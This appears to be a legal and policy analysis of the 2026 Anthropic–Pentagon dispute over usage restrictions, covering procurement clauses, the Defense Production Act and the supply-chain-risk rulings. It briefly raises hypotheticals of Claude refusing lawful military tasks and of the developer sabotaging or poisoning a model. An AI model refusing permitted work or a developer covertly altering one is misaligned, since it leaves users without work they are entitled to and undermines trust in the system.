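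These rules have gaps. Amodei pointed out that agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a long run of phone location records from a phone company, but it did not settle whether agencies may buy similar data. The weapons directive is the department's own policy, which a Secretary can change, and it does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The department's own lawyers are also usually the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret.

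If the law did prohibit everything on Anthropic's short list, the restrictions would barely limit the Pentagon. A defender of the clause can fairly reply that even harmless restrictions are a burden, because an officer can ask a military lawyer about the law but should not have to learn a different policy for each vendor. "Mass surveillance" is also an imprecise term, and if surveillance law is out of date, Congress should be the one to fix it. Anthropic would presumably answer that Congress has not done so, and that the company need not help with such surveillance until it does.

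Hegseth and Thayer argued most forcefully that a vendor's restriction works as a veto. Anthropic could not see or switch off the copies of Claude on military systems, which rebuts the most alarming version of the charge, but two incidents that Michael described to the court give it some support. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a contract dispute during an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

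Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role in operations, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any limit beyond the usage policy. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. By offering exceptions, Anthropic also made its terms more generous than a flat ban. But an exception that depends on a phone call gives the company a say at the worst possible moment, and the Pentagon's objection seems right on this point. The parties could have agreed on the exceptions beforehand, or let a military officer decide and notify the company later.

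Thayer's more careful version of the argument is that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. That is true of any supplier of critical technology, including one that signs an "any lawful use" clause and later goes bankrupt or changes its mind. Anthropic differed in saying in advance what it would object to, which gave the Pentagon both a reason to plan for a refusal and time to do so.

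### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's technical argument is that a developer knows how its model fails because it has trained the model and studied its odd cases. A customer may not discover a failure until the model is used in an unfamiliar situation, and in a weapon, that failure could kill the wrong people.

The Pentagon also tests the models, and it knows far more than Anthropic does about combat. Military commanders constantly accept equipment that sometimes fails, and Hegseth claims that choice for the department in his memorandum. If the problem is reliability, this might support giving the department a warning and a record of known faults instead of restricting use. The counterargument is that the risk would also fall on civilians who never accepted it, and that a manufacturer may reasonably refuse to sell a product for a purpose it believes unsafe. A restriction based on reliability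 should also end when the model becomes reliable enough, which Amodei accepted by offering to work on the problem.

The same argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic has technical knowledge of Claude's tendency to collect too much. But Amodei objected mainly that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and an AI company has no special expertise on that question. Anthropic is as entitled to that view as any citizen, but it needs a different justification for acting on it.

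That premise is that a seller may choose what to offer and may decline to sell, just as the government may choose its vendors under *Perkins*. Google did something similar after winning a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme using AI to identify objects in drone footage. According to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel. Google finished the work and did not seek the follow-on contracts. It still won other defence and intelligence work over the next three years, such as detecting corrosion on Navy ships and part of a large CIA cloud contract.

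Google's case also shows that a company can refuse a new term much more easily than it can abandon one it has already accepted. Defence contracts normally require the contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending, and Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel halfway through. Anthropic was in a better position because its terms already included the restrictions and the Pentagon wanted to change them.

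Thayer grants that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to one becoming embedded in military systems and then keeping control over lawful operations. That objection would be strong against a supplier that added limits after the military had come to depend on it, but it applies poorly to Anthropic because both limits were there from the start. The Pentagon can still answer that its needs changed as the models improved, and that a customer is not bound forever by terms it once found acceptable.

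Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon "may choose its contractors" and listed the ordinary tools for doing so. The government can end a contract for its own convenience, even if the company has not breached it. It can negotiate a subcontractor's removal with the main contractor, and it can decline to award new work to a company it does not consider responsible. In serious cases it can suspend or debar a contractor, after notice and a formal process. Any of the milder tools would have let the Pentagon buy on its own terms from someone else, without either side having to persuade the other.

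### Did the clause itself infringe free speech?

On the distinction Roberts drew in 2013, an "any lawful use" clause looks permissible because it covers what the buyer may do with its purchase. Anthropic could sign it, keep its restrictions for other customers and go on arguing for tighter surveillance laws. The D.C. Circuit held in September that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) reached a similar view of the refusal before either court had given a final ruling. The post argues that Anthropic's stand was principled and came with statements of principle, but that declining to sell for certain uses is not itself speech. Businesses with religious objections to covering contraception relied chiefly on a religious freedom statute for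 the same reason.

The post makes an exception for people who object to being forced to create custom expression. That could matter if officials asked a developer to retrain a model to express different values, which is much more intrusive than asking to use the existing model. Courts have not settled how far a model's training or answers count as the developer's speech.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused the clause, he would cut it off from every other agency and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Most of those customers had nothing to do with surveillance or weapons. He was using the contract to threaten sales in which the Pentagon was not the buyer. Lin later held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

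### What purchased models may say

By then the Trump administration had placed another kind of condition on AI vendors. In July 2025 the President signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is truth-seeking, which means a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means it should not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas", a term the order applies to diversity, equity and inclusion, among others. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

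The order's defence rests on the government's role as a customer. The order's opening section says the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI models but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. An agency can surely refuse a tax chatbot that gives political lectures. The order also told the White House budget office to allow for technical limits and to let vendors comply by disclosing documents, such as the standing instructions they give a model. The office's December 2025 guidance told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and ask vendors for basic documentation, and called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", as Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) reports. Because of that phrase, a vendor that falsely certifies compliance could face triple damages under the False Claims Act.

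This condition comes closer to regulating speech than "any lawful use" does, because it concerns the content of a model's answers. Its effects are more likely to stay within the contract if the developer can make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and still sell everyone else a model that answers differently. If a separate version costs too much, the company may retrain its only model, and the government's preferences will then affect what ordinary users read. The order doesn't require this. A court applying the 2013 decision would probably ask whether companies had a real alternative.

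The other objection is vagueness. Officials and developers may disagree about which answers are ideological, and the vendor bears the consequences if it guesses wrong. Hegseth's January memorandum had the same problem. Besides the lawful-use language, it barred models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days.

### The civilian clause

In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main purchasing list. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* quotes the official in charge as wanting "freedom from ideological bias" in what the agency bought. GSA's first draft of a standard AI clause, published on 6 March 2026, went much further and combined both kinds of condition.

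Under that draft, contractors would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems for "any lawful" purpose. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) notes that the draft also said a system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Unlike the licence, the ban on refusals would have applied to the model and its filters, so a company might have had to alter the product. The clause would also have overridden the terms of upstream suppliers that had no contract with the government. A small firm selling agencies a document tool would have been responsible for the AI developer behind the tool, even though it could not change that developer's standard terms. Firms on the purchasing list would have had 60 days to accept the clause or be removed.

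Industry objected to the broad licence. GSA pulled back from it in the draft of 17 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Neither that account nor MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes any return of the "any lawful" licence, so civilian agencies now appear to have a standard AI clause without the term that Hegseth ordered for the Pentagon. An agency may still ask for that term in a particular contract.

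The conditions on content remain, but they are milder. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. If it ends an order because the contractor is at fault, the contractor's costs for removing the model are capped at a quarter of the order's value.

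In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the fact that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had nearly disappeared. She noted that GSA's options were limited while the executive order stands. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call any content "ideological" and then refuse to work with the company. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment, which will give both sides another chance to change the wording.

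## Can officials compel a company to supply or alter a model?

A purchasing condition binds only a company that agrees to sell. The government can use the Defense Production Act to take that choice away, and on 24 February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it on Anthropic. No order followed, so no court has decided how much he could have demanded. That probably depends on whether the order would have required Anthropic to supply an existing model or to train a different one, which is a much larger demand.

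### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The Act had seven main parts, and in 1953 Congress let four of them lapse, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Truman had that power during the steel dispute, but his lawyers told the Supreme Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis.

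Title III, one of the surviving parts, authorizes loans, subsidies and purchase commitments for companies. Titles I and VII contain the powers that a company cannot simply decline.

Agencies routinely use Title I to give their orders priority. An agency, or one of its contractors, marks a purchase as a "rated order", and the supplier must fill it before its other orders. Under Commerce Department regulations, the supplier must answer in writing and may refuse only for certain reasons. It may refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or an order for something it does not supply. Commerce can override either refusal.

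Title I also lets the President make a company accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence needs. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Presidents have barely used it since, in the view of James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, as reported in the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). A 2012 executive order gives the allocation power over most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Secretary, so an allocation order would normally have come from Lutnick, though Hegseth's department could have placed a rated order itself.

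The President may also have to make findings first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Act requires these findings for controls on "general distribution" in that market, so government lawyers would probably argue that an order for a single customer does not need them.

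Title VII lets the government demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. Wilful disobedience under either title is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is small for a large AI company, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

In return, Congress provided that nobody is liable for damages resulting from compliance with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a rated order delays another customer's work, that customer therefore has no claim against the supplier. But the Act does not require the government to reimburse a supplier that ends up bearing costs anyway. Chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange under contracts the government had rated under the Act, and in 1984 they settled with Vietnam veterans for $180 million.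 Two of them asked the government to reimburse their share, but the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the Act did not entitle them to reimbursement.

The Act also exempts actions taken under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer challenging an order might therefore have to argue that the order exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, rather than make the easier claim that officials reasoned badly.

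### Is the Act in force?

Congress has always renewed the Defense Production Act for limited periods, sometimes after it had expired. The Act lapsed for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and for several weeks in autumn 2025. A defence bill then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

The Defense Production Act appears to be in force as of 6 December, with five days left unless Congress renews it again. On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap law that continues funding and various expiring programmes until 11 December (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The August draft moved the Act's expiry to the same date (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Trump's use of the Act for oil production on 22 October is consistent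 with that extension having become law (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

*Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts while the act has lapsed, though they can arguably still place rated orders under older ones. The act's liability shield does not expire.

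A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The limit would give a company one more argument, but perhaps not a strong one, because dozens of declared national emergencies are already in force and a President can declare another.

### The 2023 reporting order

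The government had already used the Act on AI developers in a much milder way, to require information. President Biden's October 2023 executive order relied on Title VII to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used by then. They had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The reports were about to begin in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 to make them quarterly, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

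Republicans had called even this reporting duty overreach. Rozenshtein thinks the episode both helps and hurts Anthropic. The company would find it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but a duty to report on a model is very different from a duty to supply it.

### The threat to Anthropic

People familiar with the February meeting told Bloomberg that officials talked about using the software even if the company didn't agree. Neither that report nor Heck's account specifies which part of the Act Hegseth had in mind. Rozenshtein assumed Title I, because nothing in Title VII would force a sale.

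By 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of a ban, Lawfare reported. But Trump still threatened compulsion. In the post that ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he wrote that Anthropic had better "be helpful" during a six-month phase-out, or he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply", with civil and criminal consequences. Hegseth posted that the company "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. Neither man cited a law. The Act's criminal penalties are for disobeying an order or regulation made under it, and a rated order must include a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a standard certification, none of which a social media post has.

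The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted by Rozenshtein, said that if a formal order had come, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to block it within days. A threat is harder to challenge, because there is no order for a judge to block. Baker has written that even a possible power can give the government enough leverage to get what it wants through consultation.

### Supplying the existing model

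The government's case is easiest when it only wants to buy what a company already sells. Rozenshtein considers the priority power well established, and agencies regularly use it for software. If the Pentagon used it for Claude, the Pentagon's prompts would run before other customers' when computing capacity was short.

The priority power would also have gained the Pentagon very little, because Anthropic was offering to keep supplying Claude on the terms it had proposed. It might have been useful after the ban, if Anthropic had refused to help during the phase-out. Commerce's regulations forbid suppliers to give rated orders worse terms than comparable unrated ones, but Anthropic could easily comply, since the Pentagon's usage policy was looser than the commercial one.

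### Supplying it without the usage policy

Hegseth seems to have wanted the same model without Anthropic's contractual limits. Rozenshtein sets out the arguments on each side.

The government would argue that removing a contract term leaves the product unchanged. Anthropic can refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, but only until Commerce directs otherwise. The government could also invoke the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary. Bullock thought neither side had a "slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favoured the government. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so his concession carries some weight.

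Anthropic would say that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the order would be for something it does not supply. It could add that "allocate" means dividing up a limited supply. The Pentagon already had copies of Claude but lacked permission to use them for two purposes. A judge who read "conditions" broadly enough to cover that permission would let the President rewrite almost any contract for the sake of defence.

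In a dispute over compelled supply, the court findings in the supply-chain cases would help the side they originally hurt. Lin's finding that the restrictions were purely contractual helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, but it would support the government's claim that Claude without the policy is the same product. Katsas, ruling for the Pentagon, relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" (quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), which would help Anthropic argue that the restrictions and the product cannot be separated.

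On the text alone, the government probably has a slight advantage on this demand, although it had itself accepted the restrictions at first.

### Training a different model

A demand to train the limits out of Claude looks much more like an order for a new product, because Anthropic would have to train a replacement model.

Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that the Act lets the government force companies to make things they do not normally make. Baker answers that Congress should have granted that power clearly and did not. Rozenshtein adds the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before accepting that an agency has vast power. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item.

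In March 2020, during the pandemic, Trump used the Act to order General Motors to build ventilators. The carmaker was already preparing to build them with a ventilator company, so nobody tested whether the government could have forced an unwilling carmaker to do so.

The government could try to avoid the problem by taking the weights and retraining the model itself. The requisition power might once have covered that, but Congress let it lapse in 1953.

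Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, describe the February threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture, and call it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Their description seems to go further than Heck's account, in which Hegseth demanded Claude without restrictions on its use and did not mention training. But if Claude had still refused a lawful military task after its usage policy was lifted, the Pentagon would have had good reason to ask for retraining next.

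### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

No court has ruled on an order to retrain an AI model. The closest precedent involves the locked work iPhone of a man who, with his wife, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered the phone, but its software could erase the data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed growing delays between guesses.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help the FBI by writing a special version of the phone's operating system and signing it digitally so that the phone would accept it. This would let the FBI guess passcodes by computer without delays between guesses or erasure of the phone's data. The software was to work only on that phone, and Apple could keep it on its own premises.

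Pym acted under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. The Supreme Court had used it in 1977 to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered whether the company was close enough to the matter, whether its help was necessary and whether the burden was reasonable.

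Apple asked Pym to withdraw the order. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software, and said that the larger burden would come afterwards, when police across the country asked for the same help. It also argued that Congress had considered giving the government this power but had not done so, that computer code is speech, and that the order would force it to write and sign a message contradicting its own views on security. The government replied that the work was trivial for a company of Apple's size, that code written to unlock a phone expresses nothing, and that Apple had chosen to design a phone it could not easily open.

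Another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, ruled for Apple on 29 February in a New York drug case. He held that the government was asking him to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". He reached this decision even though the phone ran older software and Apple could extract data from it without writing anything new. Orenstein did not need to decide whether code is speech, and his ruling did not bind Pym.

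On 21 March, the day before the hearing in California, the government said that an outside party had offered a way into the phone. A week later it reported success and asked Pym to cancel her order. It dropped the New York case in April after somebody supplied the passcode. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not thoroughly looked for outside help before going to court, which is a reason to be cautious about official claims of necessity.

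An AI developer could not rely on Apple's arguments alone. The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion, than under the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in the courts' powers. But retraining a large model could take far more people and computing power than the few weeks' work on one phone that Apple faced, and the military could use the result indefinitely.

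### Would retraining be compelled speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from forcing people to express its message. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied this rule to commercial work, holding that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites that contradicted her beliefs. If Anthropic's choice of values for Claude is like a publisher's choice of what to print, an order to remove those values would compel the company to build something that expresses views it rejects.

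The government would prefer to rely on a 2006 case, in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government could require law schools receiving federal money to admit military recruiters. The schools had to send out emails about the visits, but the Court considered this incidental to a rule about conduct. Training a model to identify a target looks more like what the schools had to do, or like the functional code in the Apple dispute, than like writing an essay. Few people would mistake a classified system's answer to an officer for Anthropic's opinion.

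Whether officials could compel a change to a model would depend largely on what they wanted to change. Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons largely because Claude is unreliable, and an order to make it more reliable would compel little speech. An order to make Claude argue that mass surveillance is good for democracy would be much harder to defend. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic selection of content as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but several justices doubted how far this goes.

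### Essential and dangerous

Amodei's complaint that the two threats contradicted each other has some basis in the statutes. Title I requires the government to say that the national defence needs Claude, while Section 3252 requires it to say that Claude exposes military systems to a risk of sabotage by an adversary. Lin later treated the inconsistency as evidence of the government's motive.

The government can reply that a supplier may be both necessary and untrustworthy. For years the United States launched military satellites on rockets with Russian engines. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress limited further purchases but did not ban the engines immediately, because there was no ready replacement. The Pentagon could likewise say that it needed Claude for six months and wanted to be rid of it afterwards. Anthropic complained to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was demanding continued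 service while forbidding its contractors to use Claude, but a phase-out often combines continued use with new restrictions.

The government can also argue that the restrictions themselves created the danger. The D.C. Circuit held that a supply-chain risk under Section 4713 depends on what Anthropic does, regardless of its reasons. On that view, forcing the company to drop its restrictions would remove the same risk as excluding it for keeping them, and Hegseth offered the two as alternatives.

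These replies work reasonably well for a demand about contract terms but much less well for a demand to retrain. An order to retrain would have made Anthropic build a new version of Claude, which the Pentagon's lawyers later said the company might poison. Hegseth's remark that he had many other vendors also weakened the case for necessity.

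## Excluding a company as a supply-chain risk: what the statutes allow

Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. He carried out his other threat and excluded the company, citing two statutes that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Judge Lin has since held that Section 3252 did not allow the exclusion, while the D.C. Circuit has held that Section 4713 did. The two laws look similar, and the rulings differed largely because of a few differences in wording.

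### The orders of 27 February to 5 March

In a post on Friday 27 February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude and said the government would not do business with Anthropic again. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase the model out.

About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department in a post to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also banned every "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military from doing business with the company. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a shipbuilder from using Claude in its payroll office, and a cloud company with one military contract from renting servers to Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. The government offered no evidence against that estimate.

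Agencies acted before there was a formal document. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, a service that gives agencies access to AI models. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. The agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons stockpile also sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The following Monday, 2 March, Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk. The Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer attached it to a joint recommendation, and Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. Anthropic received the two letters on 4 March.

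The letter under Section 3252 took effect at once, had no end date and gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal. The government's lawyers later described its legal effect as excluding Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from purchases involving national security systems, which include systems for intelligence work, commanding forces and weapons. Under Section 4713, Hegseth found a "significant supply chain risk" and an "urgent national security interest" that required immediate action, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic says it did not receive that determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

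On 5 March the chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defence companies. The Pentagon hardly needs a statute to remove software from its own computers, but it does need a statute or an agreed contract term to bar a contractor from using it. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, so a ban across all work for the Pentagon probably depended on Section 4713.

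### Two similar statutes

Congress passed the provision that became Section 3252 in 2010, when it worried that the global market in information technology exposed the Pentagon to attacks through its suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". Congress added Section 4713 in 2018, the year after the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. Officials have seldom used either law. When the dispute broke out, Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported use, in September 2025, concerning the Swiss software company Acronis.

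| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system's design or operation | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation |
| Effect on the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its function |
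| Systems | The Pentagon's national security systems and the technology it buys for them | Information technology that an agency or its contractors use, including outside national security systems |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance | Before the determination, with a chance to respond |
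| Urgent procedure | None, since there is no advance notice to delay | The agency head may act first, and must then give notice "as soon as practicable" |
| Review | A district court, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Section 3252 does not require a hearing before the Secretary excludes a company. Lin thought Congress left one out because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and would have no due process rights. The statute instead requires the Secretary to consult procurement officials and explain the exclusion to congressional committees. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by its Under Secretary for Intelligence.

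### Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252

Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto" and so met Section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. In her August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin answered that Congress aimed the definition at covert acts and hacks by an adversary, which do not include taking an open position on contract terms.

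The government then argued that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it lost the negotiation, citing its hostile statements to the press and its question about how the military had used Claude. Lin found that this reasoning skipped a step between arguing in public and secretly poisoning a model. Many defence software suppliers could put something harmful in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If that made a supplier an adversary, Lin wrote, the limits Congress had set would mean nothing, because the Secretary could designate any company he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

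The government can reasonably reply that officials have to judge trust on incomplete evidence, and that in security clearance decisions they resolve doubts against the applicant. A supplier that publicly quarrels with the military may well raise such doubts. Lin accepted that courts owe officials deference on national security, but Section 3252 requires more than doubt. Thayer, whose think tank supported the government, agreed with her that officials cannot end judicial review merely by invoking national security. But he complained that she discounted what the Pentagon must be able to demand from the supplier of a critical AI system. His objection concerns the Pentagon's needs and doesn't explain why Anthropic would count as an adversary.

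Lin may have put too much weight on secrecy. If a supplier openly threatened to disable the army's radios unless the Pentagon paid more, most people would still call it sabotage. It would be better to distinguish damaging a system from bargaining over the terms of its use, which is what Anthropic was doing.

The procedure was also defective. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and he must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth signed a statement that none were available. Lin found no discussion of alternatives in the Pentagon's records, and Hegseth's six identical notices to congressional committees did not discuss any either. She inferred that he had not actually made the required finding.

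The Pentagon could instead have dropped Claude through normal procurement, with Anthropic's help. Its lawyers told Lin that this would not stop other contractors from bringing Anthropic in as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael had never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary rules already bar contractors from giving debarred companies subcontracts above $45,000. But those rules exempt commercially available off-the-shelf items, which might include the ordinary version of Claude. The Pentagon would also have had to debar Anthropic first, which requires a recognised cause and a formal process. So the subcontractor problem looks real, even if the Pentagon thought of it late.

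The risk assessment also came from the wrong official. The regulations give that job to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote the assessment while negotiating with the company. He told the court that his office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganisations in 2025, but he did not say that anyone had amended the regulation or that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable. This mattered because the regulation would have given the assessment to someone with no stake in the negotiation.

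The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was plainly committed to his decision. In administrative law, an error is harmless only if it clearly did not affect the procedure or the result. Lin thought that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information, and that Congress might have objected if he had told it about the alternatives. She concluded that the designation violated Section 3252 and the regulations under it. She also held that it was arbitrary and capricious, partly because the stated reasons looked like a pretext.

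### The ban on dealing with Anthropic

Lin dealt separately with Hegseth's order that no military contractor do business with Anthropic, which she called a "secondary boycott" because it pressured the company through its customers and partners. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order, but argued that she should not take it literally because Hegseth could not have meant to issue an order he had no power to give.

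Lin could review the ban under the Administrative Procedure Act only if it was a "final agency action", meaning that the agency had finished deciding and legal consequences followed. A social media post can qualify. Lin pointed to a 2003 case in which the D.C. Circuit treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding rule. Hegseth ran the department, said the ban took effect immediately and never withdrew it. The Pentagon could also have enforced it quietly by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it, because a buyer has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. At an early hearing, the government's lawyer refused to accept an injunction against the ban and said the department "will take action as needed".

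Contractors had reason not to wait the few days for the formal letters, which applied only to work for the Pentagon. Several law firms were already warning clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and few compliance departments would risk a military contract by assuming that the Secretary had misspoken. The government's argument would also have made the least lawful orders the hardest to challenge, since an official could always say that he had not meant to give an order beyond his authority. Lin ruled the ban unlawful.

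### The order to the other agencies

Section 3252 does not let the Secretary of Defense exclude a company from other agencies' work, so the civilian agencies that dropped Claude after Trump's post needed some other authority. Anthropic relied on Section 558(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing an order except "as authorized by law".

Lin held that the Pentagon, the Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security, the Energy Department, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency had violated Section 558(b). The agencies said that they had only been doing "internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models", which would not require a statute. Lin looked at what they had said at the time. One after another, they had announced that they were cutting ties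 with Anthropic on the President's instructions, and the company had lost them as customers at once. She rejected the claim against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the records showed only provisional steps, such as suspending access until further guidance arrived.

This ruling depends on Lin's constitutional findings. The agencies' orders were not "authorized by law" because they carried out a directive that she had already found to be retaliatory and issued without due process. If a higher court reversed those findings, an agency's decision to stop using Claude would look much more like a customer's ordinary choice. Lin left every agency free to end its dealings with Anthropic by lawful means.

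Anthropic had also argued that Trump had no power to give the order. Relying on the steel seizure case, it said that neither a statute nor the Constitution let a President bar one company from the whole government. Lin rejected this claim. Anthropic had mentioned four procurement statutes only in passing and had not sued under any of them. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that a claim that the President exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic also had not shown that the President clearly lacked constitutional authority of his own.

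The steel case was an awkward comparison in any event, because Truman took private property, whereas Trump was telling his own subordinates what to stop buying, which a chief executive usually has some power to do. But Lin's ruling depended partly on how Anthropic had argued the point, so a company that sued over a specific breach of the procurement statutes might do better.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713

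On 25 September the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the Section 4713 designation. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

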